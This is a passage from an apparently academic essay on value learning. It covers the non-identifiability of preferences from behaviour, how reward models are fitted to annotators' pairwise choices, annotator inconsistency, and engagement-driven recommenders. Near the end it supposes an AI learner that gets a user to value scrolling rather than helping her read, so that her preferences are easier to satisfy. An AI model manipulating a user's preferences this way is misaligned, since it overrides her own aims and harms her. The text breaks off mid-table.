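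A learner can recover more about preferences by making stronger assumptions. If rewards depend only on the state, behavior identifies them up to a constant in suitable environments. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalization rule to pick one reward from all those that fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes the reward has a simple structure. Observing imperfect people doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), a constant reward still fits their behavior, and one remedy is to choose the reward that best separates their behavior from that of a policy known to be much worse.

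A value learner can also aim for less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads players to respond to each other in roughly the same way as they would under the true one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that data from sufficiently varied environments can guarantee good behavior in a new environment, even if the reward is not fully identified.

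A normalization may be enough for an economist who only wants forecasts, but a mentalist needs more, because a normalization is only a convention. It gives the learner one reward to work with but doesn't show that this is the reward Franz has.

### A planner and a reward

So far the learner has known how Franz turns rewards into actions, either perfectly or with a known kind of noise. People also make systematic mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner can infer about a person's preferences when it doesn't know how rational the person is.

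They describe a person as a pair. The reward $R$ is what she wants, and the planner $p$ is whatever turns her wants into a policy, including all her biases and false beliefs. A pair fits if $p(R)$ is the policy she follows. Suppose someone always picks A over B. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | She wants A and gets it |
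| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | She wants B and always fails to get it |
| Fixed response: takes A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She wants neither |

A theorem states that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

Observing behavior in more settings could reduce the ambiguity between coffee and the walk, but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner can predict perfectly what the person would do in every state. It could predict everything Franz would do in every office in the city and still be unable to determine whether he was rational, anti-rational or indifferent.

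Even a cautious machine can't avoid the problem. Suppose it has to give someone A or B, and she could value each anywhere from −1 to 1. If it picks A, the loss, or regret, could be as large as 2, because she might value A at −1 and B at 1. If it tosses a coin, the expected regret could still be 1. Whatever the machine does, some reward function fits the person's behavior and makes the machine's regret at least half the maximum possible.

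### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Many pairs of preferences and ways of acting on them can explain the same behavior, just as many theories can fit the same data. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they argue that choosing the simplest favors the wrong pairs.

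For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But we can build the three pairs in the table from the policy with a few extra lines of code. For the rational pair, we give a reward of 1 to whatever Franz does and 0 to everything else. For the fixed-response pair, we set all rewards to zero and have the planner always return the policy. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

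The intended pair has to contain more information, because it must separate Franz's mistakes from his tastes and record how large each mistake is. Suppose the program for his policy takes a million bits, the fixed-response pair adds 100, and the intended pair adds 1,000. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, the learner will favor the fixed-response pair by a factor of $2^{900}$.

The shortest program for Franz's behavior might contain his real likes and biases as intermediate steps. That doesn't help us recover them, because we can still wrap the whole program in a planner and set the reward to zero.

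Favoring simpler explanations also can't tell a learner whether it has the sign of the reward right. If a planner and reward fit the behavior, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The new pair fits equally well and is almost as simple. A learner could therefore identify all of Franz's biases correctly and still not know whether he wants what it thinks he wants or the opposite.

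Program length depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language the intended pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is more complex than its rivals. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same actions differently, and that people change their judgments of what is rational after hearing an argument. A pair that settles all such questions must contain information that the behavior doesn't. I find this plausible, but the argument about opposites is enough on its own to show that simplicity won't solve the problem.

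### Building in what we know about people

People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A likely one is that people usually choose what they want when the choice is easy and they know the options. Under this assumption, if Franz takes the cappuccino when both cups are in front of him and clearly labeled, he probably wants it, which rules out the anti-rational pair.

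A more detailed approach is to model particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) inferred preferences together with false beliefs and a bias toward immediate rewards. It modeled this bias by dividing the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, 100 dollars now beats 110 tomorrow, which is worth 55 today. But 110 dollars in 31 days beats 100 in 30, by 3.44 to 3.23. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the larger reward, then takes the smaller one when it becomes available immediately.

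In an example from Evans and colleagues, a man eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café he takes a long detour that keeps him away from a donut store. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that he prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Their model can explain the detour as a way of avoiding temptation, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent also judged that he prefers the café.

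That is close to an even split, so the experiment is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. The model also assumes that giving in to temptation is a mistake. A man who thinks life is short might say he wants the donut when he is near it, and that his earlier plan was the mistake. He could make the same three trips. Evans and colleagues did not determine from behavior which view is right, and they list finding a standard other than human judgment as a priority for further work.

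Researchers could instead try to learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and had significant practical difficulties.

### Words, brains and a game of poker

The theorem still applies if Franz tells the machine what he wants, because speaking is also behavior. A fixed-response planner can produce the sentence "I like cappuccino" as easily as it produces the order. His words help only if we assume that he usually knows what he wants and tells the truth about it. This assumption is reasonable, and often better than assuming that all his choices are rational.

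Evidence from inside a person is different, because two people can behave identically and work differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat it. Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice decides to call his bet, and either of two explanations fits:

- She wants his money. She works out the odds from the cards and concludes that she will probably win.
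- She wants to charm him by letting him win. She judges his hand from his confidence and concludes that she will probably lose.

The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether she was using the cards or Bob's manner, and so which reward she had. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled the way variables in a computer program might be.

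Physiological measurements have the same limitation as behavior. A racing pulse before a cup of coffee could be a sign of desire or dread. A researcher could find out which by comparing it with cases where she already knows what the person wants, but she knows this only by relying on assumptions of the same kind.

### The cost of a wrong model

Any method that relies on a model of the person will be somewhat wrong, because no model fully captures how what people want relates to what they do. Some errors are harmless. Franz's eight cappuccinos and two teas imply a utility gap of 1.39 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.69 if $\beta$ is 2, but cappuccino has the higher utility either way.

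A systematic error can reverse the ranking a learner infers. Suppose Franz prefers tea by 0.5, but the menu lists cappuccino first, which adds 1.89 to the log odds that he will order it. The log odds are again 1.39, so he orders cappuccino 80 percent of the time. A learner that doesn't know about the menu concludes that he prefers cappuccino. More data makes it nearly certain of this wrong answer, because its standard error falls from about 0.8 after ten mornings to about 0.08 after a thousand.

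Skalse and Abate derive conditions for how far a person's policy can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. They also review experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them. This suggests that a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. But measuring these errors requires a known reward, which nobody has for real people.

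Skalse and Abate note that a machine that only has to imitate someone can use a reward function that misrepresents the person's preferences, as long as it helps the machine imitate them. If the machine has to understand what the person wants, the reward function must be accurate.

### What each account loses

For a behaviorist, the theorem puts no real fact about preferences out of reach. The rational, anti-rational and fixed-response pairs imply the same choices in every situation, so on Gul and Pesendorfer's view they are one theory written in three ways, and she can use the rational pair for convenience. The ambiguity between coffee and the walk matters to her because the two explanations predict different choices once there is a coffee machine, but she can settle it by installing one.

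This causes her trouble when the machine has to help Franz as well as predict him. With the rational pair, everything he does counts as what he wants, including the order he placed because he misread the menu. The planner was supposed to represent the difference between such a mistake and a preference. She can appeal to what he would choose if he read the menu properly, but then she needs a reason to give that choice more weight than the one he made.

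A mentalist thinks that at most one of the pairs of planner and reward is true of Franz. She faces the problem of the dinner guest and the apples on a much larger scale, and no amount of behavior will solve it. She needs evidence from inside the person, assumptions about how minds work, or both. This doesn't refute her view, since there is a fact about why Alice called even if Bob never learns it. But she may find that nothing inside the person separates the planner from the reward. Hayden and Niv's actor, for example, learns directly which lever to pull, and it is unclear whether the weights that produce its choices belong to the planner or the reward.

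If people construct their preferences, the fixed-response pair looks less absurd. If the strong form of that view is true, the pair is roughly right about unfamiliar questions. If the weak form is true, Franz's likes and goals are the reward, and the way he combines them in response to a question is the planner. A learner would then need a different planner for each way of asking, and would have to decide which way of asking, if any, reveals what he wants.

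## What do reward models learn from human ratings?

Chatbot developers usually show a person, called an annotator, two answers to the same prompt and ask which one she prefers. Comparisons avoid the problem that people use the same scoring scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), for example, experts scored items from 1 to 5, and their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

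The developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They use the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with $\beta$ set to 1. If annotators pick $a$ in 80 percent of comparisons, the best-fitting gap in reward is 1.39, the same as for Franz's cappuccinos and teas.

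Most pairs get only one comparison, so developers adjust the network to make the whole set of picks as probable as possible. Each pick pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, by an amount proportional to the probability the network had given the loser. The push is 0.2 if the network gave the winner an 80 percent chance, and 0.8 if it gave the winner a 20 percent chance. Because the network computes rewards from text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

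The formula describes annotators correctly only if three things are true:

- Each answer has one reward, which all annotators share.
- When annotators disagree, the cause is random noise that depends only on the gap in reward.
- The gap is the same however someone words or orders the question.

This is a reflective model, with the reward as the latent variable and the picks as its indicators. Even if the model is correct, the picks reveal only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves the probability of every pick unchanged. The picks therefore can't show whether a good answer about coffee is better than a good answer about divorce.

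### One reward for many people

If annotators pick $a$ over $b$ 80 percent of the time, they may all prefer $a$ but err one time in five, or four fifths of them may always prefer $a$ while the rest always prefer $b$. The fitted gap is 1.39 in both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In their example, the developers of a college admissions chatbot ask students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of the students have high incomes and slightly prefer other content. That content is worth 1 to them and nothing to low-income students, while the grant information is worth 10 to low-income students and nothing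 to the rest. The grant information is worth more on average (2 per student, compared with 0.8), but the other content wins 80 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that with more than two answers, if the data compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. B wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average and A wins 60 percent, so the reward model ranks B first even though most annotators prefer A.

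| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would have got the higher reward. Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60 percent who prefer A to B claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would get the highest reward.

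Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest fitting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, since a wide range is a sign of hidden context. In data where some annotators had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, the ranges showed where the two goals conflicted. When they ranked answers cautiously, giving weight to the low end of each range, the model was much less likely to favor answers to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

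*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) also studied disagreement directly, by having 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 mostly borderline requests from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings. Traits of the raters, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained 2 percent, or 7 percent when the analysis included trait interactions. Fitting models to individual raters improved predictions, so part of the disagreement is systematic.

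### Do annotators have a preference to report?

A reward model with a separate reward for each annotator still assumes that each annotator has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often don't. They distinguish genuine preferences, which may not be fully settled, from constructed preferences and non-attitudes in Converse's sense. A fourth kind of response, the measurement artifact, comes from a fault in the task, such as instructions the annotator misunderstood.

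Their diagnostics check whether an annotator gives the same answer at a later time, with different wording or in a different order, and whether her answers about the same underlying value are consistent with each other. They interpret instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences. None of these checks can detect that two annotators mean different things by "helpful" if each uses the word consistently.

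They applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical answer twice with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

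Carelessness could explain those three scores, but it is hard to see what preference could. The classification also depended partly on the content, because the researchers generally called a response a non-attitude if they couldn't imagine a stable preference about that content. It is therefore not surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and the like were classified that way.

It is unclear how common such instability is. The paper's main count for PRISM is 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20 percent, but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 55 percent of 43,933 pairs. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same prompt and the same answer, and giving different scores to different answers isn't inconsistent.

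For the second check, they used three pairs of PluriHarms requests that they judged equivalent. In 17 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. But nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording.

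### The flipped harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms requests and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures seem to overstate the effect. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half should move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

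To set each label, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3 percent), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The total is 28, or 18.7 percent, which may be where the reported figure comes from. Splitting the raters at random would probably change some labels too, because so many of the requests are borderline.

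The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. For each theme, such as child harm, the researchers divided the variance of a person's ratings by the variance of a random set of that person's ratings. Suppose one rater scores requests by how dangerous they are, and her scores range from 20 to 80 within every theme. Her ratio is about 1, which the researchers read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Another rater gives 90 to every request about children and 10 to every request about money. His ratio is 0, so he counts as perfectly consistent. Li and colleagues deliberately included milder and more extreme requests, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. The flipped labels show that the two groups of raters judge differently, but not that one group lacks preferences.

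### What repeated questions could separate

Inconsistent answers could come from carelessness, from an ambiguous question or from having no preference. Constructed preferences could also produce them. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Same question later | Same content, new wording | Obvious cases | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers vary | Answers vary | Errors here too | Little change |
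| Ambiguous question | Answers vary | Answers vary | Few errors | Answers settle |
| No preference | Agreement near chance | Agreement near chance | Few errors | Little change |
| Constructed preference | Fairly stable | Many people shift the same way | Few errors | Answers may shift |

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the charge of carelessness by noting that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. This is evidence against the explanation in the first row, but it doesn't distinguish among the other three. Offering a "no preference" option would help with that, since people without a preference could then say so.

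People can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings never moved by more than a point, yet agreement between annotators was low (0.37, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Ratings this stable weren't careless, so the annotators may have disagreed because they had different ideas of "similar."

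Repeating a question once is not enough to tell noise from missing preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers again after three days, and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Two very different explanations fit the overall figure:

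- In every comparison, the annotator picks her favored answer 80 percent of the time. Two picks then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.
- She has a fixed preference in 36 percent of comparisons and tosses a coin in the rest. Two picks then agree with probability $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$.

The Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 1.39 and Converse's account of survey answers both predict that all three picks will agree 52 percent of the time, so a third round wouldn't distinguish them. With five rounds, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that all the picks will agree 33 percent of the time, and Converse's account predicts 40 percent.

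The difference affects how accurate a reward model could be. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected three expert judgments on each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. That limit is right if the experts all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the others. But if one report in every pair is favored, and each expert has an 83 percent chance of picking it, two experts would agree just as often, and a model that always chose the favored report would match an expert 83 percent of the time.

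### Swapped choices and swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They missed 91 percent of the swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. They may still have had a preference when they picked, since they could no longer see both answers by the time they explained their choice. Some of their explanations also fit the original choice better than the swapped one.

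Wu also trained reward models on data with randomly swapped labels. If annotators pick $a$ 80 percent of the time and a fifth of the labels are then swapped, $a$ wins $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ percent of comparisons. The gap in reward between $a$ and the alternative falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but $a$ still gets the higher reward. Wu found the same pattern. Swapping 10 percent of labels lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, while swapping 16 percent halved its average gap. For a larger model, the gap halved when 33 percent of labels were swapped.

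Random mistakes therefore weaken a ranking more than they distort it. Mistakes concentrated on close calls do more damage. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps, little of the signal remained. The three-day retest suggests that real annotators are probably least consistent on such pairs.

With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which answer people preferred. The model's scores still rose with answer length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels.

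### Deep values or surface features

A reward model can also learn to reward a surface feature instead of what people care about, even when the labels are perfect. Suppose annotators always prefer honest answers, and in the data every honest answer is formal and every dishonest one is informal. If the reward is $w_h \times \text{honest} + w_f \times \text{formal}$, the model's predicted choices depend only on the sum $w_h + w_f$, so no amount of this data can show whether people care about honesty or formality.

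In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's causal account, the prompt and the two answers cause rewards in the annotator's mind, which cause her pick. A developer wants to know how her pick would change if one feature of an answer changed and the rest stayed the same. A developer can't learn this from data in which two features always occur together.

Human ratings can mislead a reward model when annotators write their own prompts. Doctors ask more specialized medical questions, get answers full of jargon and tend to like them. A model that ignores who is asking might then score jargon-filled medical answers higher for everyone. Assigning prompts at random removes this bias, though people's tastes still differ.

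*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which feature of a person's choices language models rely on when more than one could explain them. In one of its illustrations, a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain the treatment options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might infer that she values explanations or that she wants family doctors.

The benchmark has two stages:

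1. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers an option with value $v_1$ and surface feature $s_1$ to one with $v_2$ and $s_2$. The values include justice and avoiding harm, and the features include formal and informal language.
2. The model predicts the user's choice between $v_1$ with $s_2$ and $v_2$ with $s_1$.

The score is the share of predictions that follow the value. Across nine models, including GPT-4.1, it was 0.30, so the models followed the surface feature 70 percent of the time. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.25. Telling them to generalize from the underlying value raised it only to 0.33.

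These predictions are not clearly mistakes. The examples fit a user who cares about formal language as well as they fit one who cares about justice, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable. They checked their material with people, who predicted the option with the favored value 91 percent of the time. But they had told these people which value the user favored, so the check doesn't show that people would infer the value from the examples. The benchmark tested chatbots reading examples in a prompt, not trained reward models. It shows which explanation the models favor when the examples support both equally.

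### What each account implies

For a behaviorist, a reward model fitted to one annotator has learned her preference among the answers she compared if it predicts her picks. With many annotators, it has learned a pattern in the group's picks. In the example with A, B and C, that pattern ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A. A behaviorist can find out whether people care about honesty or formality by asking them to choose between an honest, informal answer and a dishonest, formal one. Until people have made that choice, the model's reward for such answers is a prediction of what they would pick.

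A mentalist thinks the annotator's preference is one cause of each pick, along with her attention, her reading of the instructions and perhaps the length of the answers. The reward model has learned about her preference only to the extent that these other causes cancel out or the developers correct for them. High accuracy on new picks doesn't show that it has, because the same causes affect those picks too. The evidence would be better if the rewards also predicted what she chooses a month later, when the wording is different, and how she rates each answer by itself. Averaging over annotators makes it harder to defend the claim that the model has learned a preference, since a reward gap of 1.39 might not match the strength of anyone's preference.

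If annotators construct their preferences, the reward model has learned how people respond to two answers side by side under a particular set of instructions. On the weak form of that view, these responses are still information about their values. What the model learned should carry over to other ways of asking when one answer is better in most respects, but not when the two are close. On the strong form, annotators had no preferences about unfamiliar questions for the model to learn, and its rewards for answers to those questions reflect the task, the wording and chance. Such a model could predict choices between answers well and still be wrong about how the same people would score each answer alone, just as people's choices of the P bet don't predict the prices they put on it.

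## Which notion of preference should a value learner aim at?

Anyone who trains a reward model on people's choices has set a target for it, even if they never say so. Of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, most never defined values, 90 percent treated values as measurable, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximization. Only 9 percent based values on principles instead of preferences. The 87 percent is partly a result of the sample, which leaned toward work on preferences.

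A learner could aim at five things, and an example helps compare them. Lena opens a video app at nine most evenings for a quick look, scrolls until midnight, and tells her friends the next day that she regrets it.

| Target | What the learner tries to find out |
|---|---|
| Observed choices | What will Lena watch next, and for how long? |
| The mental states behind them | Does she like the clips, or does something else keep her there? |
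| Corrected preferences | What would she choose if she were well informed and thinking clearly? |
| The process by which preferences form | How is the app changing what she wants? |
| Norms that people can justify to one another | What may an app do to the people who use it? |

### Observed choices

The best argument for aiming at choices is that it lets Lena judge what is good for her. A company that decides she would be better off with fewer clips is overruling her, and it may be wrong. Choices are also plentiful, and anyone can check a prediction about them the next evening.

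However, a good prediction may not be what the designers wanted. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, point out that a recommender system predicts clicks while its designers hope to identify preferences. An algorithm that automates a radiologist has the same problem, because it predicts the diagnoses she makes in the moment, when she may be tired, rather than her considered judgment. They also describe a "smart" pantry that learns what someone likes by watching what she eats. If she finishes a packet of biscuits every night and wishes she didn't, a pantry that predicts her perfectly will keep restocking them.

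Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned this into a model of people like Lena. It assumes that the company only wants to make her happy, so any harm comes from misreading her and not from greed. Lena has a thoughtful self, who decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self, who reacts to the clip on the screen. While she is interested, a clip is worth $\bar{v}$ to her on average, and whatever else she could do with the time is worth $W$. After each clip, she stays interested with probability $q$. Once she has lost interest she wants to leave, but each clip has a probability $p$ of tempting her into another. The expected length of a visit, in clips, and its expected net value to her are

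$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The temptation term makes visits longer but lowers their value. With $\bar{v}$ at 2 and $W$ at 1, four versions of the app would do this to Lena:

| Version of the app | $q$ | $p$ | Clips per visit | Value to Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
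| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Most tempting she will put up with | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

A company that sees Lena watch 20 clips can't tell whether the visit was worth 20 to her or nothing. If it makes the clips any more tempting than in the last row, she foresees that a visit will leave her worse off, and she quits. The company would see her sessions grow steadily longer until she stopped visiting.

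Tempting clips are not always bad for Lena. Suppose clips get better as they get more tempting, so that $\bar{v}$ rises from 2 to 3 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. The value of a visit to her then peaks at 14.7, when $p$ is about 0.68. But her visits are longest when $p$ is about 0.95, and those visits are again worth nothing to her.

A behaviorist can reply that the company looked at the wrong choices. Opening the app, deleting it and paying for a program that blocks it are choices too, and some researchers have built recommender systems that learn from when users come back. This is an improvement. But if Lena sets a time limit at six o'clock and overrides it at half past nine, the behaviorist can record and predict both choices but has no reason to count one rather than the other as what Lena prefers.

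### The mental states behind the choices

A mentalist would have the learner find out what causes Lena's scrolling and what causes her regret. This helps because different causes call for different help. If she scrolls because she is lonely, a call from a friend would help her more than better clips would. If she loves the clips and only says she regrets them because her friends disapprove of the app, the learner should leave her alone.

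The simplest evidence beyond her choices is what she says. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter showed its users with what they said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 people, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the person was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. People then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

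The algorithm's tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, and its political tweets scored 0.18 lower. The political tweets also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations), and across all topics the algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47). Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. For political tweets, then, a learner that aimed at engagement would have moved away from what people said they wanted.

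The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by her own answers and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by people's deliberate answers therefore did not solve the problem of division, at least with so few tweets to choose from, about half of them picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

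What people say is only evidence about their minds, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behavior, including speech, fits many combinations of wants and mistakes. The learner therefore has to assume something about when Lena's words are reliable. Even perfect knowledge of her mind might not be enough. Suppose she has a strong urge to see the next clip and a sincere wish to stop watching. Both are real mental states that motivate her. Mentalism explains why she is torn, but someone still has to decide which of the two the learner should serve.

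### Corrected preferences

A value learner could aim at what the economist John Harsanyi called a person's true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He distinguished these from her manifest preferences, the ones her behavior shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Harsanyi thought that ethics should be concerned with true preferences.

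This works well for Franz's false belief about the caffeine in cappuccino, because correcting it changes his order but not what he wants. Lena's case is harder because she may not believe anything false. She knows how late it is and how she will feel in the morning.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to do without guesses about what people would want under ideal conditions. They describe a choice by the menu $X$ and the circumstances $d$, such as the time of day or the order of the options, that should make no difference to what is good for the person. One option then counts as better than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available:

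$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x, y \in X,$$

where $C(X,d)$ is what she chooses. This keeps much of what is attractive about observed choices, since a ranking counts only when all the person's choices support it. The price is that it often gives no ranking. Lena chooses to stop at half past nine when she sets the limit and chooses to continue when she overrides it, so neither option is better for her. Observing her in more circumstances can only remove rankings, never add one.

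Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to leave out a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If we left out everything Lena chooses after nine, the criterion would favor stopping. But if she is tired but knows what she is doing, she has not misunderstood her options, and we could call her choice a mistake only if we already had a view about what she really wants.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the project of correcting preferences. They argue that it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. On this view, mistakes belong to the shell, and removing them should reveal an agent with stable preferences that don't depend on context. But suppose Franz wants a cappuccino when the menu has a picture of one and a flat white when it doesn't. He knows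 that the picture affects him and he doesn't mind. He has made no error of fact or logic, so there is nothing to correct, and his preference still depends on the picture.

Daniel Hausman questioned three parts of this critique:

- that psychology gives no basis for attributing corrected preferences to people
- that there is little evidence about what those preferences are
- that policy should make it easier for people to choose, instead of satisfying their corrected preferences

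Hausman also distinguished his own view from that of the economists being criticized. He thinks preferences are evidence about what is good for a person, and good evidence only under certain conditions. On that view, we can discount Franz's order because it rests on a false belief, and we don't need to imagine a perfect reasoner inside him. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), the three critics acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticized.

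*The Econ within or the Econ above* gives a later defense based on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On this account, we need only the structural kind to correct a preference, so we don't have to suppose that she has a perfect reasoner inside her. For Lena, we would ask which preference about the app fits best with the other things she wants, such as being awake at work.

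The critics seem right about preferences that people put together on the spot, as in the wine and noise experiments, where there may be no earlier ranking for a correction to recover. They seem wrong about simple false beliefs, where a value learner can probably do the most good at the least risk. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves falls between these cases. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones, which the company could not learn from her sessions.

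### The process by which preferences form

If the aim is only for Lena's attitudes to be consistent, she could either stop scrolling or stop minding that she scrolls. A learner rewarded for satisfying her preferences may find it easier to change them than to satisfy the ones she has.

Suppose she values an evening of reading at 8 and an evening of scrolling at 3. Over the next twelve months, the app could help her to read every evening. It could instead spend the first month getting her to love scrolling, so that she values it at 10 from then on. Counting one evening a month for simplicity, the totals depend on which preferences we use to score them:

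| Plan | By the preferences she has at the time | By the preferences she has now |
|---|---|---|
| Help her to read | 96 | 96 |
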